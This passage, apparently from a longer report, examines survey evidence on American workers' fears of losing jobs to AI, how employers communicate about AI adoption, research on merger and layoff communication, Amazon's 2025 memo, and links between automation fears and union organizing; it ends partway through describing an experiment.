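| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Adults | 71% | McClain and Park |
| Technology could make my job obsolete | Workers | 27% | Saad |
| I am very or somewhat likely to lose my job to AI or automation within five years | Employees | 18% | Kemp |
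| I am very likely to lose my job to technology, automation or AI within five years | Workers | 3–4% in most rounds | Makridis |

These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would also be right to expect to keep theirs. The questions in the first two rows also look further ahead, and the adults who answered them include retired people and others with no job to lose. The 79 percent therefore doesn't measure how many workers fear for their own jobs.

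Wording matters in the other rows too. Saad's figure may be higher than Kemp's because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. Most of Kemp's 18 percent must have answered "somewhat likely", since so few workers choose "very likely".

Fear has grown on every one of these measures that has an earlier figure. Saad's 27 percent is up seven points in a year. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the share who thought they were likely to lose their job within five years was 15 percent in 2025. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce US jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026 in the Bentley-Gallup survey, and from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's.

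General unease is more common among workers than the fear of losing a particular job. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, published in February 2025, 52 percent of workers felt worried about how employers might use AI in the future, 36 percent felt hopeful, 33 percent felt overwhelmed and 29 percent felt excited. The shares total more than 100 percent because some workers reported more than one feeling. The survey is old for this subject, but it covered only workers, while Pew's 2026 poll covered all adults.

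The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and that eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting US workers a priority. People with no job at stake could give both answers, so the poll is better evidence of support for government action than of fear at work.

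### Openings, workload, privacy and skills

Current workers may keep their jobs while applicants find fewer openings. When JFF asked respondents how AI had affected their own ability to get a job, 26 percent said it had made getting one harder, 28 percent said easier, and 46 percent saw no effect. Among workers with less than a year of experience, 39 percent said harder. These workers looked for a first job most recently, though they may also be blaming AI for a weak job market.

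Employers confirm that hiring is changing, but not necessarily that they are hiring fewer people. In *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*, Marken and Malek Ash (2026) reported in December that two-thirds of employers said AI had changed what they look for in entry-level workers. An accounting firm, for example, might now want graduates who can check AI's drafts instead of writing their own, but still hire as many of them as before.

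Some workers say their employers already expect more from them than before AI became available. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of workers said this where almost everyone at their workplace used AI, compared with 25 percent where only a few people did. The Northeastern University researchers surveyed 38,375 adults online, including 20,275 workers, between June 21 and August 11, 2026, using a non-probability sample with quotas and weights. Demanding employers may also be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, workers who hear that AI will "save time" have some reason to ask whether they or their employers will get that time.

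Kemp found a smaller difference in disruption. In organizations that had adopted AI, 27 percent of employees reported a great deal of disruptive change at work over the previous twelve months, compared with 17 percent in other organizations.

There is little evidence on surveillance. JFF's 45 percent figure for privacy covers harms from AI in general, so it could include a chatbot that leaks medical details as well as software that counts a warehouse worker's pauses. Gallup has found that employees who have discussed the use of workplace data trust their leaders more to handle it responsibly. But more engaged employees also trust their leaders more, and they may be more likely to have had such a discussion.

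The surveys cover the need for new skills more than the loss of existing ones. In JFF's survey, 47 percent of workers felt they needed new skills because of AI, including 29 percent who felt they needed them within a year, while 52 percent felt no such need. The 46 percent who were concerned about overreliance or loss of human control come closer to fearing a loss of skills, but that option also covers AI systems that people can't control. Fortune quotes a worker, Pisone, who would rather make PowerPoint slides without AI because the skill took time to develop. Pisone objects to giving up a skill, and a promise of job security wouldn't address that.

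### Who worries most

Young people differ more from older people in their views of their own prospects than in their views of the country's. Lazer and colleagues found that 27 percent of workers aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative impact on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15 percent of those aged 25 to 64. In JFF's survey, 44 percent of people aged 16 to 34 had considered changing careers because of AI, compared with 4 percent of workers aged 55 and over. Some of this gap must come from age itself, because a 60-year-old has less reason to start a new career regardless of AI. A Glassdoor survey in August also found more fear among younger workers, according to CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds* (2026).

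Adults under 30 used to be less likely than older adults to expect fewer jobs in the country, but they have mostly caught up. In Pew's survey, the share of them who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 49 (74 percent) and 50 to 64 (72 percent). In the Bentley-Gallup survey, it rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year but was still below the 84 percent among people aged 45 to 59. The polls don't fully agree, since in March Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs.

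Workers' expectations also differ widely by rank. Lazer and colleagues found that 22 percent of workers who said they had limited experience and usually followed instructions expected AI to have only a negative impact on their job, compared with 9 percent of those who set strategy for their organization. The people who decide what to tell staff about AI are therefore among the least worried about it, and they may underestimate how much others want to know.

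Makridis found that in most survey rounds, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think they were very likely to lose their jobs. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. His explanation is that when a tool speeds up people's work, they also wonder whether they are still needed.

Makridis matched workers to a measure of how many of their occupation's tasks a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. Workers in occupations with more such tasks were more afraid of displacement, and the gap began to widen in early 2026. Part of frequent users' greater fear may therefore come from having jobs that AI can do more of, rather than from using AI.

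Fear is also more common where the employer has adopted AI. Kemp reports that 23 percent of employees in those organizations thought they were likely to lose their jobs within five years. Since these organizations accounted for 41 percent of all employees, the share among everyone else must have been about 15 percent. The difference is substantial, but many people worry even before AI arrives at their workplace.

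Workers who use AI can be both enthusiastic and afraid. In the Northeastern survey, 51 percent of workers who used AI at least monthly said it was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10 percent of other workers. A translator who finishes twice as many pages with AI may like the tool and still doubt that the agency will need as many translators.

### Plans, training and consultation

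In August 2026, 26 percent of workers told Gallup that their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI into its current practices (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so this is stronger evidence about American workers in general than JFF's survey or Northeastern's.

The figure has stopped rising. It was about 15 percent in 2024, and Gallup's *Employee Engagement Strategies for 2026* (2026) already reported 26 percent in March. Over roughly the same period, the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI tools rose from 38 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 41 percent in February and 49 percent in August.

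Some of the 74 percent who had not heard a clear plan worked for organizations that had no AI to explain. But in August, 49 percent of employees worked for organizations that had integrated AI, and only 26 percent of employees had heard a clear plan. At least 23 percent of all employees therefore worked for organizations that had integrated AI but had not heard a clear plan, which is at least 47 percent of the employees at those organizations. The same subtraction for late 2025 gives about 12 percent of all employees.

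An employer might explain its plan clearly without answering the questions workers care about most. An insurer could tell its staff which claims system it will install, when training starts and whom to call for help, but not that it expects to need fewer claims handlers. Its employees could truthfully say they had heard a clear plan and still not know whether they would have a job next year.

Guidance from managers is also patchy. In May 2026, 36 percent of employees in organizations that had integrated AI strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it, according to Gallup. Few people go to their employer to learn about AI, either. Nine percent of JFF's respondents said they sought information about it from their employers, compared with 31 percent who used social media and 27 percent who read news articles. (JFF's respondents included students, some of whom have no employer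 to ask.)

JFF reports that 36 percent of workers had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45 percent a year earlier. Those figures equal the shares who said they felt somewhat or very prepared to use AI effectively (19 plus 17 percent in 2025, and 25 plus 20 percent in 2024). They therefore probably measure confidence, which can fall even when training stays the same if the tools become more complicated or employers expect more.

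In JFF's survey, 37 percent of workers said they had received AI training at work. JFF reports 31 percent for workers without a four-year degree, but 34 percent for the women in that group and 42 percent for the men. The group's average can't be lower than both, so the overall figure of 37 percent is more plausible. Lazer and colleagues found that about a third of workers who used AI at least monthly had received formal training from their employer. Of the trained workers, 83 percent saved at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 67 percent of untrained users, though employers may choose to train the people whose work suits AI best.

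JFF also asked whether employers had consulted workers "in some way" about how they used AI tools. Fifty-six percent said they had never been consulted, 19 percent said their employer had asked for feedback, and 24 percent said they were actively involved in discussions. Elsewhere JFF describes the 24 percent as having served on an AI committee or similar group, which would be a surprisingly large share of workers.

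Workers with less than a year of experience were the least likely to have been consulted, and 70 percent had never been asked. Among those with one to three years of experience, 48 percent had never been asked, which is below the average. Thirty-six percent of people without a four-year degree and 39 percent of women said their employer had consulted them, compared with 51 percent of people of color.

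Consultation "in some way" can include asking for feedback after a tool is already in use. A hospital could install a note-taking system on every ward and then send nurses a satisfaction survey, even though they had no influence over whether the hospital bought the system or which tasks it took over. The share of workers whose employers consulted them before choosing a tool is probably well below 43 percent.

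### Do workers and employers agree?

Littler's 17 percent and Gallup's 26 percent both suggest that good communication about AI is the exception, but neither figure can be used to correct the other because the surveys asked different questions. Littler asked managers about proactive and consistent communication with employees concerned about AI's consequences, while Gallup asked workers about a plan for integrating AI. A worker might report a clear plan after a single well-written memo, which would hardly count as consistent communication.

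Littler's survey also counts employers, while Gallup's counts workers. If large companies communicate more than small ones, that alone could explain a nine-point difference.

The available answers from workers about how well managers communicate are slightly more favorable than managers' own. If managers had greatly exaggerated, workers' answers would probably be much worse. This is only modest evidence that Littler's respondents did not exaggerate much, because the questions set different standards. A proper test would ask managers and workers at the same companies whether management had explained how AI would affect jobs.

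Employers' and workers' answers are closer on training. In Littler's spring employer survey, 43 percent of employers trained staff in specific AI tools, and 37 percent of the workers JFF surveyed had received AI training at work. Some difference is expected, because an employer that trains only its marketing department can still report that it offers training.

The employer and worker surveys differ most on feedback. About 61 percent of employers in the labor survey offered employee feedback forums, but only 43 percent of the workers JFF surveyed had been consulted about AI in any way, even informally by a manager. Many employers apparently have a way to hear from workers but don't use it to discuss AI.

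### Job losses so far

Workers' fears of losing their jobs within five years can't be checked against the record yet. What Gallup can measure is whether employers that have adopted AI are already cutting staff more than others. Kemp compared employees' answers in February 2026:

| Employees' organization | Hiring and expanding | Letting people go and shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Has adopted AI | 34% | 23% |
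| Has not adopted AI | 28% | 16% |
| Has adopted AI, 10,000 or more employees | 30% | 33% |
| Has not adopted AI, 10,000 or more employees | 36% | 23% |

Across organizations of all sizes, AI adopters were both hiring more and cutting more than employers without AI, and reports of growth exceeded reports of shrinking by about the same margin in both groups. Among the largest employers, however, adopters were slightly more likely to be shrinking than growing, while those without AI were clearly more likely to be growing.

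That pattern gives employees of very large companies more reason to worry, but it doesn't show that AI caused the cuts. A bank with falling profits might buy AI tools and dismiss staff under the same savings plan. The percentages also measure how many employees saw their organization shrink, not how many jobs were lost, so a company that cut 50 positions can look the same as one that cut 5,000.

Employers' reports suggest that job losses attributed to AI were still limited in the spring. Littler found in March that 11 percent of employers had reduced their workforce because of actual or expected AI use. If those employers were of average size and each cut 5 percent of its jobs, they would have eliminated about half a percent of all jobs. If each cut 20 percent, the total would be about 2 percent. Both estimates are far below the 18 percent of employees who expect to lose their jobs, though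 that expectation covers five years and AI adoption has grown since March.

Economists disagree about whether AI threatens jobs. McClain and Park cite economists who warn that it does, and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who argued in June 2026 that there was no evidence of AI eliminating jobs and that it was creating them. Workers can also fear for their jobs without mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that when the payroll company ADP published a worldwide survey of workers in March, its chief economist, Nela Richardson, said it showed widespread job insecurity despite three years of historically low unemployment.

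Gallup reports that workers who rarely use AI appear more vulnerable to job loss, though frequent users fear it more. A data analyst who uses AI every day may overestimate the risk, while a clerk who never uses AI may not realize that a colleague with AI can now do both their jobs.

Workers have at least as much reason to fear fewer openings as to fear dismissal. In March, 14 percent of the employers Littler surveyed had reduced hiring because of AI, slightly more than had reduced their workforce. In September, 30 percent expected fewer entry-level positions.

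## Why do employers keep quiet, and does talking help?

Employers have some good reasons to wait before talking to staff about AI, mainly that many haven't decided what to do with it. Talking probably does help once workers know or suspect that a change is coming, as long as the information is specific and the employer keeps its word. Most of the evidence comes from mergers and layoffs that predate today's AI, and little of it comes from experiments.

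### The case for waiting

A company without a settled plan for AI has little to announce. In March, more than a third of the employers in Littler's survey were still considering whether to reassess jobs because of AI. Littler's *Agentic AI in the Workplace* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, encourages employers to rethink functions around what the software can now do. A payroll department in the middle of this may not know how many clerks it will need.

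Some well-known advice on managing change also allows leaders to withhold some information. *Successful Organizational Change* (Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer, 2018) compares seven popular guides with the research. Two of the guides accept that complete openness isn't always necessary, while another calls for full transparency. One guide tells leaders to describe their goals without naming the structures and systems they intend to change, because naming them can provoke resistance. But researchers had directly studied only one of the seven guides, so the advice is mostly the opinion of experienced consultants and professors.

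Forecasts about AI can also be wrong. A July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 the forecasts were close, with over 20 percent of businesses expecting to be using AI within six months and just over 21 percent doing so. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. A firm that accurately predicts whether it will use AI can still be wrong about how AI will affect its jobs, which is what its workers want to know.

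Workers may also take a forecast as more certain than it is. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers sees a 30 percent chance that it will need 40 fewer of them within two years. The average handler's risk of losing the job is 6 percent (0.3 × 40/200). If management says that up to 40 jobs could go, many handlers will think their risk is 20 percent, and some will assume that the decision has already been made. Good news carries a similar risk. If a manager truthfully says in January that the company has no plans for cuts, staff will still remember a broken promise if cuts come in June. This argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

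At least one documented case supports the fear that good people will leave. Workforce, a trade publication for HR managers, published a first-hand account of a high-tech factory that announced its closure a year ahead. The plant needed its engineers and technicians until the end, but they were also the employees who could most easily find other jobs. Headhunters began calling soon after the announcement. A warning about AI is milder, since most of the staff will probably stay employed, but a software company that says it may need fewer testers could lose its best testers first.

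### How many firms have any AI to explain

Most American firms may still have nothing to tell their workers about AI, because they neither use it nor plan to. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the Census Bureau's figure had reached about a quarter.

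Older Census figures are much lower (about 9 percent in mid-2025), partly because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job ads should answer yes to the new question and probably no to the old one.

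*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. This implies that the average firm with AI had about twice as many employees as the average firm without it. Census data to August 2026, collected in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, show AI use rising steadily with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

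Not using AI could explain much of the silence among small American firms, but it explains very little of the silence in Littler's results if the labor survey's respondents resembled those in its spring employer survey, where only 6 percent reported no AI in any function. The fact that 63 percent of employers thought job cuts unlikely doesn't explain much of it either, because an employer that expects to keep everyone has good news and loses little by sharing it.

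### Silence that nobody chose

Some employers may be quiet without having decided to be. Levine's explanation, for example, is that some treat AI as an IT matter, but the evidence for this is indirect. Most of the labor relations strategies that Carolino describes did not include an AI strategy. This may mean that employers plan the two separately, but it doesn't show that separate planning causes the silence.

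Managers may also lack answers. Stouten and colleagues found research supporting the view that managers are often not ready for change themselves, and that employers may need to prepare them before attempting a complicated one. Where managers handled change well, their staff reported less stress and less skepticism. Yet only one of the seven popular guides discusses how to prepare managers to deliver the message and take questions. The other six explain that communication matters but give a supervisor little help when an employee asks whether to start looking for another job.

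Leaders may also keep quiet because they believe they have already communicated. AB magazine, which covers business and accounting, says that leaders usually think they communicate well, while employees habitually say they don't. That can't be the main explanation in Littler's survey, because most respondents did not claim to communicate proactively and consistently.

The regulatory changes and cost pressures that Littler blames are also plausible causes. A company that has just cut its HR budget may have nobody free to plan briefings, and legal limits on what employers can say could make cautious lawyers prefer that employers say less. But these explanations remain conjecture until somebody asks quiet employers for their reasons and checks the answers against what the employers did.

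### What silence may cost

The main argument for talking early is that workers think about AI whether or not management mentions it. The University of Kentucky describes research on mergers, which found that employees who worried more about changes to their jobs were more likely to leave, taking their knowledge with them. Without a proper discussion, they heard unfounded rumors and imagined every change that might happen. The suggested remedy is for managers at each level, down to the front line, to meet with their direct reports and discuss how the merger will affect their work. Videos and town halls about the benefits of the merger are not enough.

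This finding weakens the argument that silence keeps good staff. Headhunters called the factory's engineers because everyone knew about the closure, but an engineer who has heard only rumors can answer a headhunter's call too. The employer then loses someone who might have stayed if told the job was safe.

Employees who found communication inadequate were also more likely to listen to rumors, according to AB magazine. This is a correlation, and rumors could make the communication seem inadequate. Someone who has heard from colleagues all week that the office is closing may judge the official memo more harshly.

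*Managing Workforce Reduction* (1993) examined the reactions of 44 employees, each from a different company that had downsized. They wanted to hear about company plans as early as possible, resented employers withholding information, and thought their own input could have improved how the cuts were carried out. The sample is small, and a preference doesn't prove that earlier news would have left them better off, but these employees had seen how their employers' approach turned out.

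Early notice could also give workers time to retrain, which many workers in JFF's survey expected to need to do. If a translation agency announces in January that it will switch to machine-written drafts in December, its translators have most of a year to learn to edit them. If it waits until November, they have almost no time to learn, and if the January announcement mentions only "new ways of working", they don't know what to learn. This is a strong argument for early notice, but it depends on employers knowing which skills they will want, and those with unsettled plans often don't.

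The last argument concerns employees' willingness to adopt AI. Littler's *AI at Work*, a podcast episode, is about why employees aren't embracing AI as quickly as expected. One possible explanation is that a claims handler who suspects the software will replace her has no reason to help improve it. Stouten and colleagues report that employees who trust management are more likely to accept its reasons for a change and view the change favorably. On AI specifically, Makridis concluded from Gallup's surveys that managers reassure workers but that using AI more does not. These findings compare people in different circumstances, so they can't separate the effect of what a manager said from the effect of safer jobs, which may be more common at companies with good managers.

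### An experiment with two plants

Experiments on this subject are rare. Kettley (1995) explains in *Employee Morale During Downsizing* that researchers can seldom measure morale before and after the news because employers don't usually let them in when announcing job cuts.

Schweiger and DeNisi (1991) got access to a company that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a communication program meant to tell them what the merger would involve, while those at another received limited information. The researchers collected data four times, so they could see whether any benefit lasted.

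The preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on employees, and the benefit lasted throughout the study. Some measures returned to roughly their pre-announcement levels, which implies that the announcement itself did harm, that information afterwards repaired part of it, and that other measures had not fully recovered.

A merger resembles the introduction of AI in that both can make a whole job unnecessary through no fault of the person doing it. Kippenberger (1998), in *Benefits of internal communication*, summarizes what appears to be the same case, a merger of two Fortune 500 light manufacturing companies. The companies planned to combine some product lines, sales and distribution, and to cut redundant staff in some divisions. If this is the same merger, the preview helped even though some employees had reason to fear for their jobs.

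The study's main weakness is that it compared only two plants. A better-liked manager at the plant with the preview, or a rumor of closure at the other, could have produced the same results even if the preview had no effect. Measuring both plants repeatedly helps, because the researchers could compare changes instead of just final scores. Surveying a thousand more employees at each plant would not have solved the problem, since everyone at a plant has the same manager and hears the same rumors. A study of twenty plants, ten with the preview and ten without, would have been far more convincing.

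The experiment also tested a different choice from the one many employers face over AI. Employees at both plants already knew about the merger, so the result supports giving people detailed information after an announcement. It provides little evidence about whether to announce something that might never happen. The result is more relevant to an employer that has told staff it is buying a scheduling system than to one still deciding whether to buy it.

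Later work is less encouraging or less conclusive. *Communications effect on employee anxiety and loyalty during a merger* (La Beur, 2001) reports an experiment in which 119 students, described as working adults, responded to imaginary merger announcements that varied in how the news arrived and how detailed it was. La Beur expected an accurate source to reduce anxiety, detail to preserve loyalty, and knowledge of one's future job status to maintain productivity, but the results supported none of these predictions. Because this is a master's thesis and no participant's job was at risk, it shouldn't outweigh a study of people living through a real merger, though it does count against the idea that more detail is always better.

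Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed airline pilots three times while another airline took over their employer. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt about the acquisition. However, the researchers did not control how much each pilot heard, and the number who answered fell from 140 to 104. Those who stopped answering may have been the unhappiest or the busiest.

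### Explanations and fairness in layoffs

Research on layoffs gives a better idea of what an employer should say when the news is bad. One analysis cited by Stouten and colleagues found that employees who were given an explanation for a change were 43 percent less likely to retaliate or resist. If 10 in 100 employees would have done so without an explanation, about 6 would do so with one.

Stouten and colleagues also cite research in which people felt more unfairly treated after an inadequate explanation than after none at all. Explanations counted as adequate if they were clear and reasonable. Saying that there was no other feasible option worked better than defending the decision, which is awkward for employers that adopt AI by choice. Tellers, for example, may not believe a profitable bank that says it has no alternative to automation.

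Two studies of people who had been laid off differ on how much explanations matter. *Perceived fairness of layoffs among individuals who have been laid off* followed people over time and examined the explanation they received, their severance pay, and whether they had any way to get the decision corrected. It found that receiving an explanation was important. Konovsky studied 353 people and found that only the way the employer had made its decisions predicted whether they would recruit for their former employer or wanted more regulation of layoffs. Neither explanations nor benefits predicted these reactions.

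The two studies may conflict because the layoffs differed or because the researchers asked different questions. Neither study assigned explanations at random, and people who are furious about losing a job may remember the explanation they got as worse than it was. Still, Konovsky's result gives employers reason to doubt that a well-written message will make up for an arbitrary choice of whom to dismiss.

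How employers deliver the news of a layoff also matters. Richter, Koenig and Schieren found that people who were treated with respect during a layoff thought it fairer and felt less negative about the employer. They preferred to hear the news from their direct supervisor, and hearing it from an outside consultant made them more likely to feel that the employer had broken its unwritten obligations to them.

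*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that people's reactions were more closely related to the fairness of the procedure when the outcome was bad. An employee who loses a job to software will probably want to know who decided, on what grounds, and whether anybody checked that the software could do the work.

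Brockner, Konovsky and colleagues (1994), in *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity*, found consistent results across three groups: people who had been laid off, colleagues who kept their jobs, and employees who knew they would soon be laid off. The last group is the closest to workers who learn early that AI will replace them, and its results suggest that how an employer treats people still matters after they know they are leaving.

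### Amazon's memo of June 2025

On June 17, 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, emailed employees to say that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce in the next few years. He said Amazon would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds of job, but admitted that it was hard to know how these would balance out over time. ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"* quotes the email's main points.

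Jassy's email also suggested that staff attend AI training and learn to get more done with smaller teams, Chapman (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, Del Rey (2025) reported that Jassy wrote that people who embraced the change and became fluent in AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact". That wording does not promise that they would keep their jobs.

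Quartz, citing Business Insider, reported that some employees called the message demoralizing on the company's internal Slack channels and accused Jassy of caring more about AI hype than about people. One joked that there was nothing more motivating on a Tuesday than reading that AI would take your job. Another credited him with at least saying "the quiet part out loud". Edwards (2025) describes a CNBC interview soon afterwards in which Jassy repeated that AI would automate routine jobs and said it would create opportunities in advanced technology fields.

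Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Jassy told investors in October that the first round had more to do with the company's culture than with money or, for the time being, AI. His forecast of a smaller workforce had come true within months, but it isn't clear that AI was the reason. An employee who followed the email's advice and spent the summer learning AI tools still couldn't have known from the email which teams Amazon would cut. If AI wasn't the main cause of the cuts, learning to use it may not have offered much protection.

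The Slack comments are weak evidence that candor backfired, because they came from people who chose to post and a reporter chose which ones to quote. No survey shows how anxious Amazon's staff were before the email, or whether hearing nothing until October would have upset them less. The case does show that workers could do little with the information, since the email gave only a direction and a vague period, with no numbers, departments or date by which anyone would know more.

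The factory in the Workforce account gave its employees worse news than Amazon did, but in a form they could use. They knew the plant would close in a year, so an engineer could weigh a headhunter's offer against a known end date. Managers also prepared a plan to retain key employees until the closure, which addressed the risk that they would leave early once they knew. Parts of the process proved harder than managers had foreseen, and a plan to keep people for a year is a smaller commitment than retraining them or finding them other jobs. Still, it was more than Amazon employees got from the June email, which offered only encouragement.

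### Which parts of a message matter

The most useful facts are about a person's own job. A billing clerk who is told "from March the software will draft the invoices and you will check them" knows what to learn and what to ask, but can't act on "AI will transform our industry." AB magazine says that communicating more often is rarely the right answer on its own. It describes research by Wenhao Luo and colleagues that identifies several styles of communication, including one that gives employees full information about benefits and risks so that they can judge the arguments for themselves.

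In their review, Stouten and colleagues found relatively little research on the role of time in organizational change, and the popular guides disagree. One advises going slowly at first so that people can get used to the idea, then carrying out the change quickly. Another recommends urgency from the start. Timing is harder with AI because the tools keep changing. Frequent change has no clear beginning or end, and one study in the review suggests that managers may have to keep offering reassurance throughout. An employer that can't say what it will decide can usually still tell workers when it will decide, so they know when to expect news.

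Commitments help only if the employer keeps them. *Impact of hospital mergers on staff job satisfaction* tracked staff from three years before regulators approved their hospitals' mergers. Satisfaction rose during the early consultations, dipped while staff waited for a decision, and recovered after approval. Soon after the merger, staff entered what the study calls a stage of shock, as the better services and career prospects they had heard about failed to appear. The study measured satisfaction but inferred the reasons for the changes, so broken promises may not be the whole explanation. Still, it shows why employers shouldn't judge their AI briefings by how workers feel right afterward.

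Rice Business' *Keep It 100* similarly advises companies to promise employees only what they can deliver. It bases this on research on company mergers, in which productivity rose when firms acted on their stated values. This is a correlation, and successful firms may simply find it easier to keep promises. One of the guides Stouten and colleagues reviewed describes a blunter mismatch between words and actions, in which a company dismisses staff while its managers take luxury trips by private jet.

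A chance to influence the decision may matter as much as the information. Kettley found some evidence that people are far more receptive to change when they think they can help shape it. Konovsky's finding about how employers make decisions is consistent with this, and so is the 44 employees' belief that they could have improved their companies' cuts. Workers can influence a decision only if the employer asks them before making it. One of the guides recommends presenting early plans as proposals, so that staff believe their comments will be taken seriously. This also answers part of the case for waiting, because a proposal doesn't have to be settled and workers are less likely to mistake it for a promise.

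Empty reassurance fails when workers can check it. A hospital that tells its medical typists "nobody needs to worry" while it tests transcription software on two wards will lose their trust as soon as a nurse mentions the trial. It could instead tell them which wards are testing the software, when it will decide whether to buy it, and how to report mistakes they find. It could also promise that no typist will lose their job before a certain date, but only if it can keep that promise.

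## Does silence about AI lead workers to unions?

Fear of losing a job to automation probably makes workers somewhat more interested in joining a union. The available research doesn't directly test whether an employer's silence about AI adds to that interest. Littler's survey can't settle the question either, because it records what employers expect unions to do and what came up in their dealings with unions.

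### What employers expect from unions

Carolino reports that 87 percent of Littler's respondents, about 579 people, believed unions would use employees' concerns about AI replacing or altering jobs to encourage organizing in the coming year. This is a forecast of what unions will do, so it could be correct even if workers take no notice. For example, a union could lead every leaflet at a warehouse with AI and still collect too few signatures to ask for a vote. As reported, the forecast is also about unions in general, so a respondent could agree with it and see no risk at their own workplace.

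In Littler's survey, 87 percent of respondents expected unions to use worries about AI, and only 17 percent reported proactive and consistent communication about it. At least 70 percent therefore expected unions to use these worries but did not report that kind of communication. If they all accepted Littler's theory that talking to staff makes a union less likely, and thought their own workplace was at risk, they would have a strong reason to talk more. Some probably doubt the theory, and others probably think unions will target other workplaces.

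Job displacement and workforce reductions came up in union discussions or collective bargaining for 58 percent, and changes to job responsibilities or productivity expectations came up for 56 percent. Carolino doesn't say what group these are percentages of. Only about 37 percent of respondents had any unionized employees in 2025, so if the share was similar in 2026, the group can hardly be all 665 respondents. It is more likely to be employers with unionized staff, in which case the 58 percent would be about 22 percent of all respondents.

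If so, these figures are about workers who already have a union. Nurses who ask about transcription software during contract talks may have joined their union twenty years ago over pay. The figures suggest that AI's effects on jobs have become a common subject of bargaining, but not that AI brought anyone into a union. They also don't show who raised the subject, since an employer that wants to cut jobs may have to bring it up. Among organizations with unionized workforces, 43 percent had themselves used AI in bargaining, if Carolino's "43" is a percentage.

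The headline of Colletta's article, "AI is fueling union interest", goes further than the survey figures that Carolino reports, because none of them measures workers' interest in unions. To find out whether that interest is growing, researchers would have to ask workers or count union petitions and votes.

### What employees cited in 2025

A year earlier, employers hardly connected AI with unions. In its 2025 survey, Littler asked employers that had been through an organizing effort in the previous two years which reasons their employees had given for supporting it. It asked the other employers which factors they thought were most likely to make employees consider supporting one. Both groups could choose several answers from lists that left out pay and benefits.

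| Factor | Cited by employees, according to employers with recent organizing | Thought likely by employers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Work/life balance | 38% | Among the top three |
| Input into business decisions | 31% | 15% |
| Job security | 29% | Among the top three |
| Mental health and wellbeing | Under 10% | 19% |
| Inclusion, equity and diversity | Under 10% | 15% |
| AI integration | Under 10% | 7% |

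Littler notes that the 7 percent for AI was higher than the figure among employers with recent organizing. That group included about 190 employers, so at most about 13 reported that employees had cited AI.

The figures of under 7 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in 2026 don't measure a one-year change, because they come from very different questions. The 2025 question, put to employers with recent organizing, was about employees' reasons for organizing between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The 2026 question was about unions' tactics in the year ahead. An HR director could truthfully say that no employee mentioned AI during last year's campaign and still be certain that unions would mention it in the next one.

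The 2025 figure may also be too low. A bookkeeper who joins a union because new software can do her work might say only that she wants her job protected, and her employer would then tick "job security". Littler similarly suggested that concern about AI could turn into demands about job security. Even so, this question is the closest either edition comes to recording why workers organized, although it relies on employers' accounts.

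The survey's result for input into business decisions is more relevant to silence about AI than its result for AI itself. Employers that had been through organizing were about twice as likely to name such input as those that had not (31 percent against 15 percent). Employers without that experience may underestimate how much their staff want a part in decisions, which could easily include decisions about AI.

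### An experiment on fear of automation

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), the economists Golin and Rauh tested whether bad news about automation makes workers more inclined to join a union. They surveyed 4,284 people in the US labor force, aged 24 to 54, in March and April 2022. Participants came from a survey company's online panel, with quotas to match the workforce on sex, age, education, type of occupation and region.

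Each participant first estimated their chance of losing their job or failing to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35 percent. A randomly chosen half then received no information, as a control group. The other half saw an average estimate for their occupation and how it compared with their own answer. Golin and Rauh told some of them that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and the rest that it came from people in similar jobs. In fact, all the figures came from a survey of workers in May 2020. Finally, all participants estimated how likely they were to join a union, or to stay in one if already members.

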